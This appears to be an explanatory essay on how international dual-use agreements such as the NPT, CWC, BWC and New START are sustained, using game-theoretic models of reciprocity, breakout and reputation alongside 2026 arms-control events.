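# How international agreements on dual-use technology are sustained through compliance, reputation and verification

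## What a dual-use agreement asks of the states that sign it

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications, or both harmless and dangerous ones. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs, a rocket that launches weather satellites can carry a warhead, and a data centre used to model proteins can also be used to train an AI system for military planning. Since the 1960s, states have signed several agreements that restrict the dangerous applications of particular technologies and leave the civilian ones open. The best known is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968.

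Under most of these agreements, each party gains if everyone holds back but may gain more by cheating while the others hold back, and no court or police force can compel a party to keep its word. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute between states only if both accept its jurisdiction. The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force, but any of the five states that the NPT allows to keep nuclear weapons (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can veto a resolution. Leaving is also usually lawful. An NPT party may withdraw on three months' notice if it declares that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. States that stay in such an agreement and comply do so largely because they judge it worthwhile.

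### What the parties promise

Some agreements limit the number of weapons a state may have. New START, the last treaty to cap American and Russian strategic arsenals, allowed each side 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers in all, according to the Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026). Under this kind of limit, a missile in a silo counts regardless of what its owner intends to do with it. Numerical limits work poorly for chemical and biological materials, because the same substance can be used in medicine or in a weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) therefore restrict the purposes for which a party may hold toxic chemicals or pathogens, and allow only the kinds and amounts that its permitted work justifies.

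Whether the CWC permits tear gas depends on how it is used. Police may fire it at rioters, but soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, in November 2026, the British government accused Russia of using it as a method of warfare in Ukraine. Russia denies using chemical weapons. The accusation rests on a report by Ukraine, which is Britain's ally and a party to the war. According to the statement, staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, have confirmed that the report's method meets their standards, but Britain was still asking the organisation to identify those responsible independently.

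Deciding whether a state is complying with a dual-use agreement takes two steps. Monitoring is collecting information about what the state is doing, and verification is using that information to judge whether it complies. For example, a government might monitor a site by photographing a new building from a satellite, then conclude during verification that the building houses undeclared centrifuges. Another government could draw the opposite conclusion from the same photograph. The judgement gets harder the more alike the civilian and military versions of a technology look.

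Compliance means conduct that matches what an agreement requires, whether or not the agreement caused it. Suppose a treaty caps each party at 100 missiles. One state had planned to build only 40, so it complies without changing its plans. Its rival had planned to build 300 and stops at 110. The rival is in breach, but it has built 190 fewer missiles than it would have without the treaty. That reduction is the treaty's effectiveness, which can't be determined from compliance alone. The depth of an agreement is how far it requires a state to depart from what it would have done without one. Here the depth is zero for the first state and 200 missiles for the second.

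A state can also comply with one part of an agreement while breaking another. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) recounts that Russia stopped admitting New START inspectors and sending the required data in 2023, while both governments said they still observed the treaty's numerical limits. The United States had by then lost much of its ability to check Russia's claim.

### The game played once

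Game theory gives the difficulty a compact form. Take two rivals, A and B, each with plants that enrich uranium. They agree to enrich only for reactor fuel. Each then decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to comply or to cheat by making weapon material in secret. Four payoffs matter to each of them:

- T, for cheating while the other complies: 4
- C, for mutual compliance: 3
- R, for an open race in which both cheat: 1
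- S, for complying while the other cheats: 0

The numbers stand for everything a government cares about in the outcome, including the cost of the weapons, the risk of war and the trouble at home. Each cell below gives A's payoff and then B's.

| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A cheats** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B complies, A gets 4 by cheating and 3 by complying. If B cheats, A gets 1 by cheating and 0 by complying. Cheating is better for A whatever B does, so game theorists call it A's dominant choice. B faces the same payoffs, so both cheat and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had complied. Any game with payoffs in this order (T > C > R > S) is a prisoner's dilemma.

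Trust does not get the two states out of this dilemma. Let *p* be the probability that A assigns to B complying. A then expects 3*p* from complying and 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1, from cheating. Cheating is therefore one point better for A, however likely A thinks B is to comply. Signing a treaty does not by itself change any of the four payoffs. To escape the dilemma, something has to change the payoffs or make the parties play repeatedly with memory of the last round.

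### When the payoffs run in another order

The prisoner's dilemma is an assumption about what governments want, and for a given technology it may be wrong. Suppose that a secret programme costs more than the advantage it brings, or that the weapon endangers its owner, as a contagious pathogen might. Mutual compliance then beats successful cheating. With C at 4 and T at 3, and the other payoffs as before, the result is an assurance game:

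| Assurance | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A cheats** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now wants to do whatever B does. If *p* is the probability that B complies, A expects 4*p* from complying and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) from cheating, so A complies once it believes *p* is at least one half. In general, the threshold is (R − S) / [(C − T) + (R − S)]. The race can still happen, but only because each side doubts the other. An inspector who truthfully reports that B's plants comply can stop it without any threat of punishment. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same report alone would not stop A from cheating, because A does better by cheating when B complies.

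The other change is to let R exceed C. With R at 3 and C at 1, the two states are in deadlock:

| Deadlock | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 1, 1 | 0, 4 |
| **A cheats** | 4, 0 | 3, 3 |

Cheating is again each state's best choice whatever the other does, but this time both states prefer the resulting race to mutual restraint. Neither therefore wants the agreement, and better inspection would not change that. One state with these preferences is enough to rule out a binding agreement.

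Conduct alone does not show which of the three games two governments are in, because any of them can produce an arms race. The end of New START in February 2026 fits each game, depending on whom one believes. President Trump called the treaty badly negotiated and said that it was being "grossly violated", the Kyiv Independent reported. A player who complied while the other side cheated, and so received S, would make the same complaint. Mackenzie Knight-Boyle of the Federation of American Scientists, in NDTV's *US And Russia Enter Uncertain Era As Key Nuclear Pact Expires*, warned that both countries could begin loading hundreds of stored warheads onto their missiles for fear that the other was doing so. Such fear determines a player's choice in the assurance game but does not affect it in the prisoner's dilemma above. Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control,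 told the Conference on Disarmament that an extension would not have benefited the United States even if the law had allowed one, Fox News reported. An official in deadlock would say this, but so would one holding out for better terms, which makes such statements weak evidence of what a government prefers.

There is a general argument that real deadlock should be uncommon. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, start from the waste in arming. By their figures, the world spent about 2.2 per cent of its output on its militaries in 2016. States arm to get better settlements of their disputes, but in principle two sides could negotiate the settlement a race would produce and save the money. Some deal should therefore leave both better off than the race, with C above R. The usual explanation for why states don't reach such a deal is fear of secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman find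 this incomplete, because a state can let the other side monitor it. If monitoring exposes cheating at once and the other side responds at once, A can no longer get the payoff of 4 and must choose between 3 and 1. Their own explanation is that monitoring this thorough can also expose a state to attack, a problem discussed in a later section.

The argument establishes that some deal is better than the race, but the proposed deal may not be. China has an estimated 600 warheads, according to the Kyiv Independent, and Fox News puts the American total at roughly 4,000. A freeze at those numbers would lock in China's inferiority, and Beijing might well prefer to keep building. Deep American cuts could reverse that preference. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that Trump described the Chinese position in roughly this way, saying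 China would stop if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons. This is one bargainer's paraphrase of another, but it illustrates how C depends on the limit negotiators set, so two states can be in deadlock over one limit and in a prisoner's dilemma over another.

### Six agreements

Most of the evidence below comes from six agreements. Five concern weapons. The sixth, the Montreal Protocol, concerns refrigerants, propellants and other industrial chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It is included because these chemicals are useful to industry and dangerous to everyone.

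| Agreement | What it limits | Signature and entry into force | Inspections | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Spread of nuclear weapons beyond five states | 1968, 1970 | Yes, by the International Atomic Energy Agency | In force; 191 parties |
| Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) | Biological agents and toxins for hostile purposes | 1972, 1975 | None | In force; 189 parties |
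| Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) | Toxic chemicals for hostile purposes | 1993, 1997 | Yes, by the OPCW | In force; 193 parties |
| INF Treaty | American and Soviet (later Russian) ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | 1987, 1988 | Yes, until 2001 | Ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew |
| New START | American and Russian strategic warheads, missiles and bombers | 2010, 2011 | Yes; Russia suspended its participation in 2023 | Expired on 5 February 2026 |
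| Montreal Protocol | Production and use of ozone-depleting chemicals | 1987, 1989 | None; parties report their own figures | In force; practically universal |

A treaty can remain in force while its parties disagree sharply. Almost every state is a party to the NPT. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) lists India, Israel and Pakistan as notable exceptions, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Yet in May 2026 the parties' periodic review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the main obstacle was a sentence stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on it. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on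 nuclear sites under international inspection. The failure to agree on a document does not change what the treaty requires, and it is poor evidence of whether any state is building nuclear weapons. The 191 parties will review the treaty again in 2031, as Việt Nam News' *11th NPT Review Conference under Việt Nam’s presidency concludes* (2026) notes.

The BWC has no independent body to verify compliance, which Prior (2026) treats as its central weakness in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*. The Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 review conference said that it had broken a 21-year deadlock and put verification back on the agenda (remarks recorded by CBW Events, August 2026). The working group that came out of that conference had five negotiating days left after its August session, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working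 to Keep Up* (2026). Its recommendations are due at the next review conference in 2027.

The CWC binds 193 states, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*, and its parties have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared. That record does not cover weapons they failed to declare. As late as August 2026, Syria was still destroying 42 munitions from the fallen Assad government's chemical programme, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

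New START has no successor in sight. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that Trump turned down President Putin's offer to keep to the treaty's central limits while the two sides worked out a new framework. The American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November and announced a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their joint statement contained no steps towards limits, and no negotiations were under way in December.

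Scholars disagree about why states comply with dual-use agreements and why they sometimes stop. Those who stress reciprocity hold that a state complies because the other parties would respond to its cheating by ceasing to comply themselves, so it would gain from cheating for one round and lose the benefits of cooperation for many. Those who stress reputation argue that states outside the treaty would also be less willing to sign agreements with a known cheat. Scholars of the managerial school attribute most violations to vague texts and weak administrations, and prefer to settle them with talks and technical help rather than penalties. Sceptics reply that compliance looks so good because governments mostly sign up to what they would have done anyway. Scholars of verification argue that compliance depends on whether the other parties can detect a violation in time to undo the advantage it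 brings.

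## Reciprocity as the reason states comply

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, both states cheat because neither faces consequences later. Real rivals, however, deal with each other for decades. If state A secretly makes weapon material this year, state B may find out and start making its own next year, and A then loses the restraint it gained from B by signing. Scholars who stress reciprocity hold that the prospect of this response keeps A compliant.

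The political scientists Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane gave the argument that states comply because of reciprocity its best-known form, in separate books in 1984 and a joint article in 1985. Oye's *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985), the introduction to the symposium that included their article, starts from the fact that sovereign states cannot guarantee their promises. Reciprocity can work without such guarantees, even if the parties neither trust nor like each other and no outsider punishes violations. In the First World War, small units facing each other on the Western Front kept up unofficial truces against the orders of their high commands, because either side could start shooting again if the other did. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) gives a Cold War example in which each superpower could leave the other's spy satellites alone, knowing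 that an attack on one would bring an attack on its own.

Keohane explained what treaties and international organisations add if they cannot enforce anything. Written rules settle in advance what counts as cheating, and regular reports make cheating easier to see. When one arrangement covers several issues, a state that cheats on one of them puts more at risk. Summarising Keohane, Thompson (2009) notes in *The rational enforcement of international law* that such arrangements are also hard to rebuild. A violator may therefore lose the whole arrangement and not just one round of cooperation.

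### How patient a state must be

Suppose A and B play the enrichment game every year. Each complies until it sees the other cheat, and from then on cheats for ever. Game theorists call this rule a grim trigger. The discount factor δ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a state gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's. If A complies for ever, it receives C + δC + δ²C and so on, which sums to C/(1 − δ). If A cheats, it gets T once and R in every later year, or T + δR/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good when

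C/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δR/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

**δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).**

Suppose a state's payoff in each round is 4 if it cheats while the other complies, 3 if both comply, and 1 if both race. If cheating once leads to a permanent race, a state does better by complying when δ, the weight it gives the next round's payoff relative to this round's, is above 1/3. A state with a δ of 0.9 values permanent compliance at 30 and cheating at 13, so it complies. A state with a δ of 0.2 values them at 3.75 and 4.25, so it cheats.

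The discount factor, δ, reflects both a government's impatience and the chance that the agreement will still matter next year. A government that gives next year's payoff a weight of 0.95 but sees only an 80 per cent chance that the agreement will last until then has an effective δ of 0.76. Fearon lists elections, unstable governments and domestic pressure to renege among the things that can lower δ.

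So far B notices the cheating after one year. If A can cheat for *n* years before B sees it and responds, A collects T in each of those years and R afterwards. The same algebra then gives

**δⁿ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).**

In the example, δⁿ must be at least 1/3. A state with a δ of 0.9 will comply if its cheating could stay hidden for at most 10 years (0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35, and 0.9¹¹ about 0.31). At a δ of 0.7, the limit is 3 years. Better monitoring can therefore make up for impatience. Fearon derives the same condition in continuous time, where *e*^(−*r*Δ) replaces δⁿ, with *r* as the discount rate and Δ as the detection lag.

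He also shows that lopsided deals are harder to enforce between equally powerful states. If negotiators shift the terms so that mutual compliance is worth 3.5 to A and 2.5 to B, A's threshold falls to 1/6 but B's rises to 1/2, and the deal holds only if both states comply. At a δ of 0.9, B would now cheat if it could hide for more than 6 years, compared with more than 10 under the even deal.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which ended American and Soviet nuclear tests in the atmosphere, nearly meets the model's conditions. Each side could easily tell if the other had resumed testing and could reply in kind, so *n* was small. Fearon calls the treaty "straightforwardly self-enforcing". Negotiations on a ban on all tests, including those underground, had by then lasted six years, and the two sides still disagreed about how many inspections the Soviet Union would accept. The contrast fits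 the delay formula. However, compliance with the 1963 treaty does not prove that fear of a reply caused it, because either state might have given up atmospheric tests anyway once it could test underground.

### What the folk theorem proves

A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither state can do better by changing its own strategy alone. According to the folk theorem for repeated games, players who are patient enough can sustain in equilibrium any feasible average payoffs that give each of them more than it could get if the others did all they could to lower its payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma above, that minimum is the race payoff of 1. Permanent compliance gives each state 3, so patient states can sustain it without a court to enforce it.

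The theorem does not show that states will comply. If B will cheat every year whatever A does, A gets 1 a year by cheating and 0 by complying, so A cheats too. The race is therefore an equilibrium at every value of δ, including those close to 1. Two patient governments that both see the advantage of restraint can stay in the race forever because neither expects the other to stop.

Unequal bargains are also equilibria. If A openly cheats every fourth year while B always complies, A averages 3.25 and B averages 2.25. A patient B would accept this because the alternative is 1. The theorem gives no way to choose among these outcomes. One interpretation, from Harstad's *On International Cooperation* (2024), is that negotiations let the parties coordinate on a good equilibrium. A treaty can help them do this without changing any payoffs, by changing what each party expects the other to do.

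The result also depends on an open-ended future. If both states know that the game ends in year 10, neither can be punished for cheating that year, so both cheat. They then have nothing to lose by cheating in year 9, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Taken literally, this argument would rule out reciprocity under any treaty with an expiry date. Fearon gives it little weight because it fails under small changes to its assumptions, such as some uncertainty about when the last round will come. Governments that may extend or replace a treaty usually face that uncertainty.

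States too impatient to keep the full agreement may still keep a weaker one. Harstad explains, for climate agreements, that when the discount factor (δ) is below the threshold, the best self-enforcing deal has less restraint than the parties would like but more than they would show with no deal. For instance, a shallower limit on enrichment might give each state a payoff of 2 if both comply, and 2.2 to a state that cheats alone. The threshold is then 0.2/1.2, or 1/6, so a state with a δ of 0.25 would keep this agreement even though it would break the deeper one.

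### Punishments that end

A grim trigger deters well, but a single mistake can end cooperation permanently. If B misreads a satellite photograph and stops complying, both states race for the rest of the game. A much shorter punishment is usually enough to deter cheating. Suppose the states answer a violation with one year of racing and then return to compliance. By cheating, A gains one point this year and loses two next year, so it complies if 2δ is at least 1, or δ is at least 1/2. With two years of racing, the threshold falls to about 0.37, close to the 1/3 required under permanent punishment. If detection is slow, the punishment must be longer, though not necessarily much longer. At a δ of 0.9, two years of racing are just enough to deter cheating that stays hidden for three years.

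The best-known forgiving strategy is tit-for-tat, which complies in the first round and then copies the other side's last move. In *The evolution of cooperation* (2006, first published in 1984), Axelrod reports computer tournaments in which programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. Tit-for-tat was the most robust program. It never cheated first, answered cheating at once, forgave as soon as the other program complied again, and was easy for opponents to understand. The tournaments show that a simple reciprocal rule can do well against many kinds of opponents. They are weaker evidence about governments, which often can't see the other side's last move clearly. If two states play tit-for-tat and one mistakenly believes that the other cheated, they take turns punishing each other from then on, and each averages 2 a year instead of 3.

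The prospect of forgiveness can weaken deterrence. After A cheats, both states know they would do better to return to compliance at once than to race for a year. If A expects B to return to compliance for this reason, the threat of a race does not deter A. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, therefore requires a punishment to be collectively as well as individually rational, which means that the states supposed to carry it out must not prefer, as a group, to call it off. Economists call an agreement that meets this condition renegotiation-proof.

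Two states can meet this requirement if the violator makes amends. After cheating, A complies for a year while B does not, and then both comply again. B receives 4 during that year, so it has no reason to let A off early. A receives 0, but it accepts this if δ is at least 1/3, because refusing would only postpone its return to 3 a year. Under the same condition, the prospect of that year also deters the original violation. A year of penance therefore requires the same patience as the threat of a permanent race, but it preserves the agreement.

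### More than two parties

When an agreement has 190 parties, a state that responds to a violation by suspending its own compliance cannot easily limit the effects to the violator. If a state builds a nuclear weapon because its neighbour did, the new weapon also threatens countries that did nothing wrong. Thompson, reviewing a book by the legal scholar Andrew Guzman, describes two situations in which reciprocity fails entirely. In one, the violator keeps benefiting from the agreement because nobody can exclude it. In the other, the injured state cannot sensibly suspend its own compliance. For example, no government could credibly threaten to mistreat its own citizens because another government had mistreated its citizens. Biological weapons raise a similar problem, since a contagious agent made in reply to a violation could harm its maker and bystanders.

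In 1998, Barrett modelled compliance with environmental treaties among many countries, where one country's restraint benefits all the others. Each country chooses whether to comply, and complying costs it a fixed amount but benefits every country, including itself. Suppose the cost is 5 and the benefit to each country is 2. With three countries, full compliance gives each of them 6 − 5, or 1. If one cheats, the other two each get 4 − 5, or −1, if they keep complying and 0 if they both stop. They will therefore stop, and a country considering cheating can foresee that it would end up with 0 instead of 1.

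With ten countries, full compliance is worth 15 to each. If one cheats, it gets 18, and the other nine get 13 each if they keep complying or 0 if they stop. A threat to abandon the agreement is now hard to believe, because the nine would lose far more by carrying it out than they lost from the violation. In general, the threat is credible only if the number of countries is no more than one plus the ratio of cost to benefit, which here means three. With a cost of 5, two hundred countries could meet this condition only if each gained about 0.025 or less from full cooperation. Barrett concludes that a self-enforcing treaty can sustain full cooperation worldwide only when the total gains from it are small.

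The result follows from assuming that the innocent parties must respond as a group. Instead, the nine could let two of their members stop complying for a year while the offender makes amends. Those two would get 16 each, more than their usual 15, so they would not agree to early forgiveness. The offender would drop from 15 to 11, which deters it if δ is at least 3/4. The other seven would also drop to 11, so they would have strong reason to press for leniency. Selective punishment of this kind can hold a large agreement together as long as a majority of its members cannot overrule the few who punish.

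Weapons agreements also differ from environmental ones in that violations rarely threaten all parties equally. A secret enrichment plant matters most to the owner's neighbours and rivals, who can respond without waiting for other states. A treaty with 190 members may therefore depend on far fewer reciprocal relationships. This partly answers the legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner. According to Guzman (2006), in *Reputation and International Law*, they think two-party treaties can solve some problems of cooperation but doubt that treaties among many states can.

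A state that wants to escape an agreement's limits can also withdraw. Barrett argues that a treaty that can deter withdrawal can easily deter open violation, because a member can do no more harm to the others by breaking the rules than by leaving. Secret violation is more tempting than either. A state that withdraws from the NPT has to announce it and can expect others to react, whereas a secret violator, as Harstad points out, can expect the others to keep their promises until they find out. In *Environment and Statecraft*, which surveys more than three hundred environmental treaties, Barrett (2005) concludes that a treaty has to change states' incentives so that they have reasons to join as well as to comply. The Montreal Protocol does this by restricting trade with countries outside it.

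### A long future makes the terms worth fighting over

The derivation above assumes that an agreement already exists, but states first have to choose its terms. Fearon argues that a long future can make an agreement harder to reach as well as easier to enforce. In his model, two states must settle on one of two deals before they can cooperate. Both prefer either deal to none, but each has a different favourite. They hold out, although both are worse off without an agreement, until one gives in. They then play the repeated prisoner's dilemma on the other's terms.

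Patience raises the stakes in the first stage. If the better deal is worth one point a year more than the worse one, the difference is worth 10 points in total to a state with a discount rate of 10 per cent and 100 points to a state with a rate of 1 per cent. Waiting also hurts the patient state less. In one of Fearon's examples, each side loses 5 points a year without an agreement, gets 0 a year from the worse deal and gets 1 a year from the better deal. If the states do not settle at once, the average delay is one year at a discount rate of 10 per cent. The same formula gives an average delay of two years at 5 per cent and ten years at 1 per cent.

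Fearon's main historical case is the early Cold War. In a June 1955 memo, the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet bloc "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output", and advised against giving up the bargaining power this gave the United States. Matthew Evangelista, a historian of the period's arms talks, infers that most American officials preferred the arms race to any agreement they could imagine reaching. Fearon reads Dulles as holding out for better terms later, since both Dulles and President Eisenhower regarded the race as costly. The memo supports that reading of Dulles, though Evangelista holds that the military chiefs did not share Dulles's view of the costs and could block concessions. The negotiations that produced the first strategic arms agreements in 1972 fit Fearon's argument better. Satellites had largely solved the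 monitoring problem by then, and the hardest disputes were over which missiles to count and how many missile defences to allow.

Fearon notes that governments negotiate seriously only when they expect to be able to enforce the result. The record of serious negotiations therefore leaves out agreements that fear of cheating prevented, so it cannot show that cheating matters less than bargaining. He also concedes that he cannot measure leaders' patience well enough to test whether it lengthens delays.

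Defenders of reciprocity can draw several replies from his own paper. The long delays arise when the parties have only two deals to choose from. If they can offer any compromise and know each other's interests, standard bargaining models predict immediate agreement, however patient they are. If they are unsure of each other's interests, the delays can return, because a party can hold out to prove that it needs better terms. In negotiations among many states, a stubborn party is under pressure because the rest may settle without it, although this threat does not work against a state whose participation is essential. A standing forum for negotiation can also help by supplying precedents and making failure more embarrassing. Finally, the parties can agree to a shorter deal, which leaves them less to fight over but also gives each of them less to lose by cheating.

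This does not undermine reciprocity once an agreement is in place, but it means that the lack of an agreement between patient rivals is poor evidence that they could not have enforced one.

### When one success ends the game

The threat to stop complying deters a violation only if carrying it out would still hurt the violator afterward. If one Cold War superpower had hidden a hundred missiles, the other could still have built a hundred more in reply. But other violations might prevent retaliation. Fearon gives the example of a civil war settlement, in which a faction that takes power can use it to eliminate its opponents or weaken them permanently. Tit-for-tat cannot enforce such an agreement, because the victims may be unable to respond.

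Breakout is a violation that gives a state a decisive advantage before the other parties can respond. Suppose a secret programme, if it succeeds, gives A a payoff of 10 every year afterwards. If it fails, B responds and both states are in the race, with a payoff of 1 a year each. Let *q* be the chance of success. If A is very patient, the first year hardly matters, and cheating is worth about 10*q* + (1 − *q*) a year, compared with 3 for compliance. A therefore cheats if *q* is above 2/9. Greater patience does not deter A, because the gain from success lasts as long as the punishment would have. If success is certain, there is no threshold for δ above which A complies, and no later punishment can deter it.

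The parties must then stop the violation before it succeeds. The response window is the time they have to do this, from the start of a secret violation to the last moment when a response can still undo its advantage. At a δ of 0.9, reciprocity alone could sustain compliance even if cheating went undetected for ten years. But if a secret programme needed only four years to reach breakout and the other side needed one year to respond effectively, the other side would have to detect the programme within three. Negotiators can lengthen the window by placing the limit further from the weapon. For example, a violation begins earlier under a ban on enrichment above reactor grade than under a ban on assembling bombs, so the other parties have more time to detect it and respond.

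## Reputation as the reason states comply

A state's reputation is what other states believe, based on its past conduct, about how likely it is to keep its commitments. When a state breaks an agreement, other governments, including some with no stake in the dispute, may trust it less. They may refuse to sign later agreements with it, or demand more in return for its promises. Scholars who emphasize reputation argue that states comply partly to protect it, even when their treaty partners could not usefully respond to a violation by ceasing to comply themselves.

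### Guzman's three mechanisms

Andrew Guzman set out the fullest version of this argument in a 2002 article and in his book *How International Law Works* (2008). He assumes that governments pursue their own interests and place no value on obeying the law for its own sake. They can still have three reasons to keep a treaty: reciprocity, retaliation and reputation. In retaliation, other states go beyond ceasing to comply themselves and impose a costly penalty, such as sanctions. Reputation determines the terms a violator can get in later agreements.

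One of Guzman's examples is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles. *Rational Choice, Reputation, and Human Rights Treaties* (Geisinger and Stein 2008) reproduces the payoffs he assigns to it. Each side gets 100 if both comply and 80 if both violate. A side that violates alone gets 200 and leaves the other with −50. By the repeated-game condition, reciprocity alone sustains compliance only if the discount factor δ is at least (200 − 100)/(200 − 80), or 0.83. The threshold is high because an arms race that lowers a state's payoff from 100 to 80 is a mild punishment.

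Now suppose that a violation also costs the violator an amount L in every later year, because other states offer it worse terms. The condition becomes

**δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R + L).**

With L at 20, the threshold falls to 100/140, or 0.71. A state with a δ of 0.75 would break the treaty if it feared only reciprocity, but would keep it if it also feared damage to its reputation.

Guzman relies on reputation most where the other two mechanisms are weak. Retaliation hurts the state that carries it out, so each injured state would rather another state did it. *The limits of reputation on compliance* (Brewster, 2009) explains that imposing a reputational penalty does not hurt the injured states, because they only revise their estimate of the violator. Guzman compares reputation to collateral, which a state puts up when it signs and forfeits if it defaults. Thompson thinks this account underestimates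 retaliation, since a powerful state with enough at stake may be willing to punish a violator alone.

### How others learn from one act

Probability theory shows how much one act should change a reputation. Suppose other governments think that state A is reliable with probability 0.8, and that reliable states violate an obligation 5 per cent of the time and unreliable ones 50 per cent. Among 100 states that look like A, 80 are then reliable and 20 are not, and 4 of the reliable states and 10 of the unreliable ones would violate the obligation. If A violates it, the probability that A is reliable therefore falls to 4/14, or about 0.29. The other 76 reliable states and 10 unreliable ones would comply, so if A complies, the probability rises to 76/86, or about 0.88.

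A prospective partner wants to know how likely A is to break its next promise. Before A acts, the partner's estimate is 14 per cent. It rises to 37 per cent if A violates and falls to 10 per cent if A complies. A violation moves the estimate much further than an act of compliance because reliable states rarely violate, but even unreliable states comply half the time. After a single violation, A needs four acts of compliance to bring the partner's belief that it is reliable back above 0.8.

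These figures assume that observers could learn something from whether the state complied. In Guzman's model, other states expect a state with a good reputation to comply as long as the burden of compliance is no more than X, and a state with a bad reputation to comply up to a lower burden, Y. If Y is 2 and X is 5, both kinds of state comply when the burden is 1 and violate when it is 8, so observers learn something only when it lies between 2 and 5. Iceland would gain no reputation by promising not to invade Lesotho and keeping that promise. Likewise, a country in a civil war loses little by neglecting an environmental treaty if parts of its territory have become too dangerous for its officials, because nobody expected it to comply.

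Observers may therefore learn little from a long record of compliance. Suppose an obligation is so easy that reliable states keep it 99 per cent of the time and unreliable ones 97 per cent. An observer who puts the probability that a state is reliable at 0.80 would raise it to only 0.803 after one act of compliance. Under a cap of 100 missiles, a state that never wanted more than 40 can comply for decades without showing what it would do if it wanted 150.

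*Reputational Capital and the International Criminal Court*, a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris replying to Guzman's book, disputes this. Most members of the court will never send troops abroad, so membership places no burden on them, yet they look better for having joined and the states that stayed out look worse. Geisinger and Stein raise a similar puzzle about human rights treaties, which some governments sign even though they prefer the practices the treaties forbid. Both examples suggest that governments want the esteem of others. But Brewster distinguishes being a "good global citizen" from having a reputation for compliance. A state that refuses to join the court breaks no promise, and one that joins without taking on any burden gives its partners little evidence about whether it would keep a promise that was hard to keep.

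A violation that nobody sees has no effect on reputation, and weak monitoring also reduces how much reputation an honest state can gain by complying. Suppose that only one violation in five is detected. Over one round, 99 per cent of reliable states and 90 per cent of unreliable ones will then appear to have complied. A clean record raises the belief that A is reliable from 0.80 to 0.81, compared with 0.88 if everyone could see what A did. A state that violates the agreement undetected gets the same small improvement as one that complied.

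### One reputation or several

Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, argue that a state can have more than one reputation, rather than the single one assumed so far. A state often keeps some agreements much better than others, and its partners would be foolish to ignore the difference. At the time of the paper, the United States was behind on its United Nations dues but had paid its bills to NATO. Officials in each organisation knew about the other record but still based their plans on how the United States had treated their own organisation.

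They trace the differences to the burden of compliance, which rises and falls for reasons particular to each agreement. A recession may tempt a government to raise tariffs without affecting its willingness to destroy chemical weapons. A violation should therefore worry the violator's partners in another agreement only if the same kinds of pressure affect both agreements and the violator values the other agreement no more than the one it broke.

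Suppose state A has an arms agreement with a minor neighbour worth 2 to it, and another with its main rival worth 10. If a budget crisis raises the cost of keeping either agreement to 4, A breaks the first and keeps the second. If the cost rises to 12, A breaks both. The neighbour should therefore worry when A cheats the rival, but the rival learns much less when A cheats the neighbour. As a result, reputation best protects powerful states, whose agreements others value most, although they need that protection least.

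Downs and Jones apply this to the time a few Haitian security men turned back American troops at Port-au-Prince. An American official called it a blow to his country's credibility. In their view, Washington had no need to reassure Germany afterwards, because no German official would have thought it valued its commitments to Haiti and Germany equally. They also note that European and North American governments fought together against Slobodan Milošević's Yugoslavia while quarrelling over the banana trade.

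Many apparent cases of a bad reputation spreading from one issue to another are actually sanctions, since governments often punish a violation in one area by cutting cooperation in another. Downs and Jones point out that a government worried about a partner's reliability would cut cooperation where the next violation would most hurt its own interests, whereas sanctions cut cooperation where the violator will suffer most. The sanctions on Iraq for breaking its agreement on weapons inspections were therefore an attempt to force a change of conduct, and do not show that trading partners expected Iraq to default on its commercial contracts.

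Guzman accepts that reputations may be separate, but denies that this makes them weak. If trading partners look only at a state's conduct in trade, each act in that area counts for more. A government that expects to negotiate many more trade agreements then has a stronger reason to keep its present ones than if its trade record were only a small part of a general reputation. By the same argument, a government has little to lose in an area where it expects few further agreements. In his later book, Guzman compares a violation to a stone dropped in a lake, which makes smaller ripples further away. Brewster replies that the effect elsewhere could be positive. If a Green party wins an election, other governments might expect the country to keep its environmental treaties better and its trade treaties worse.

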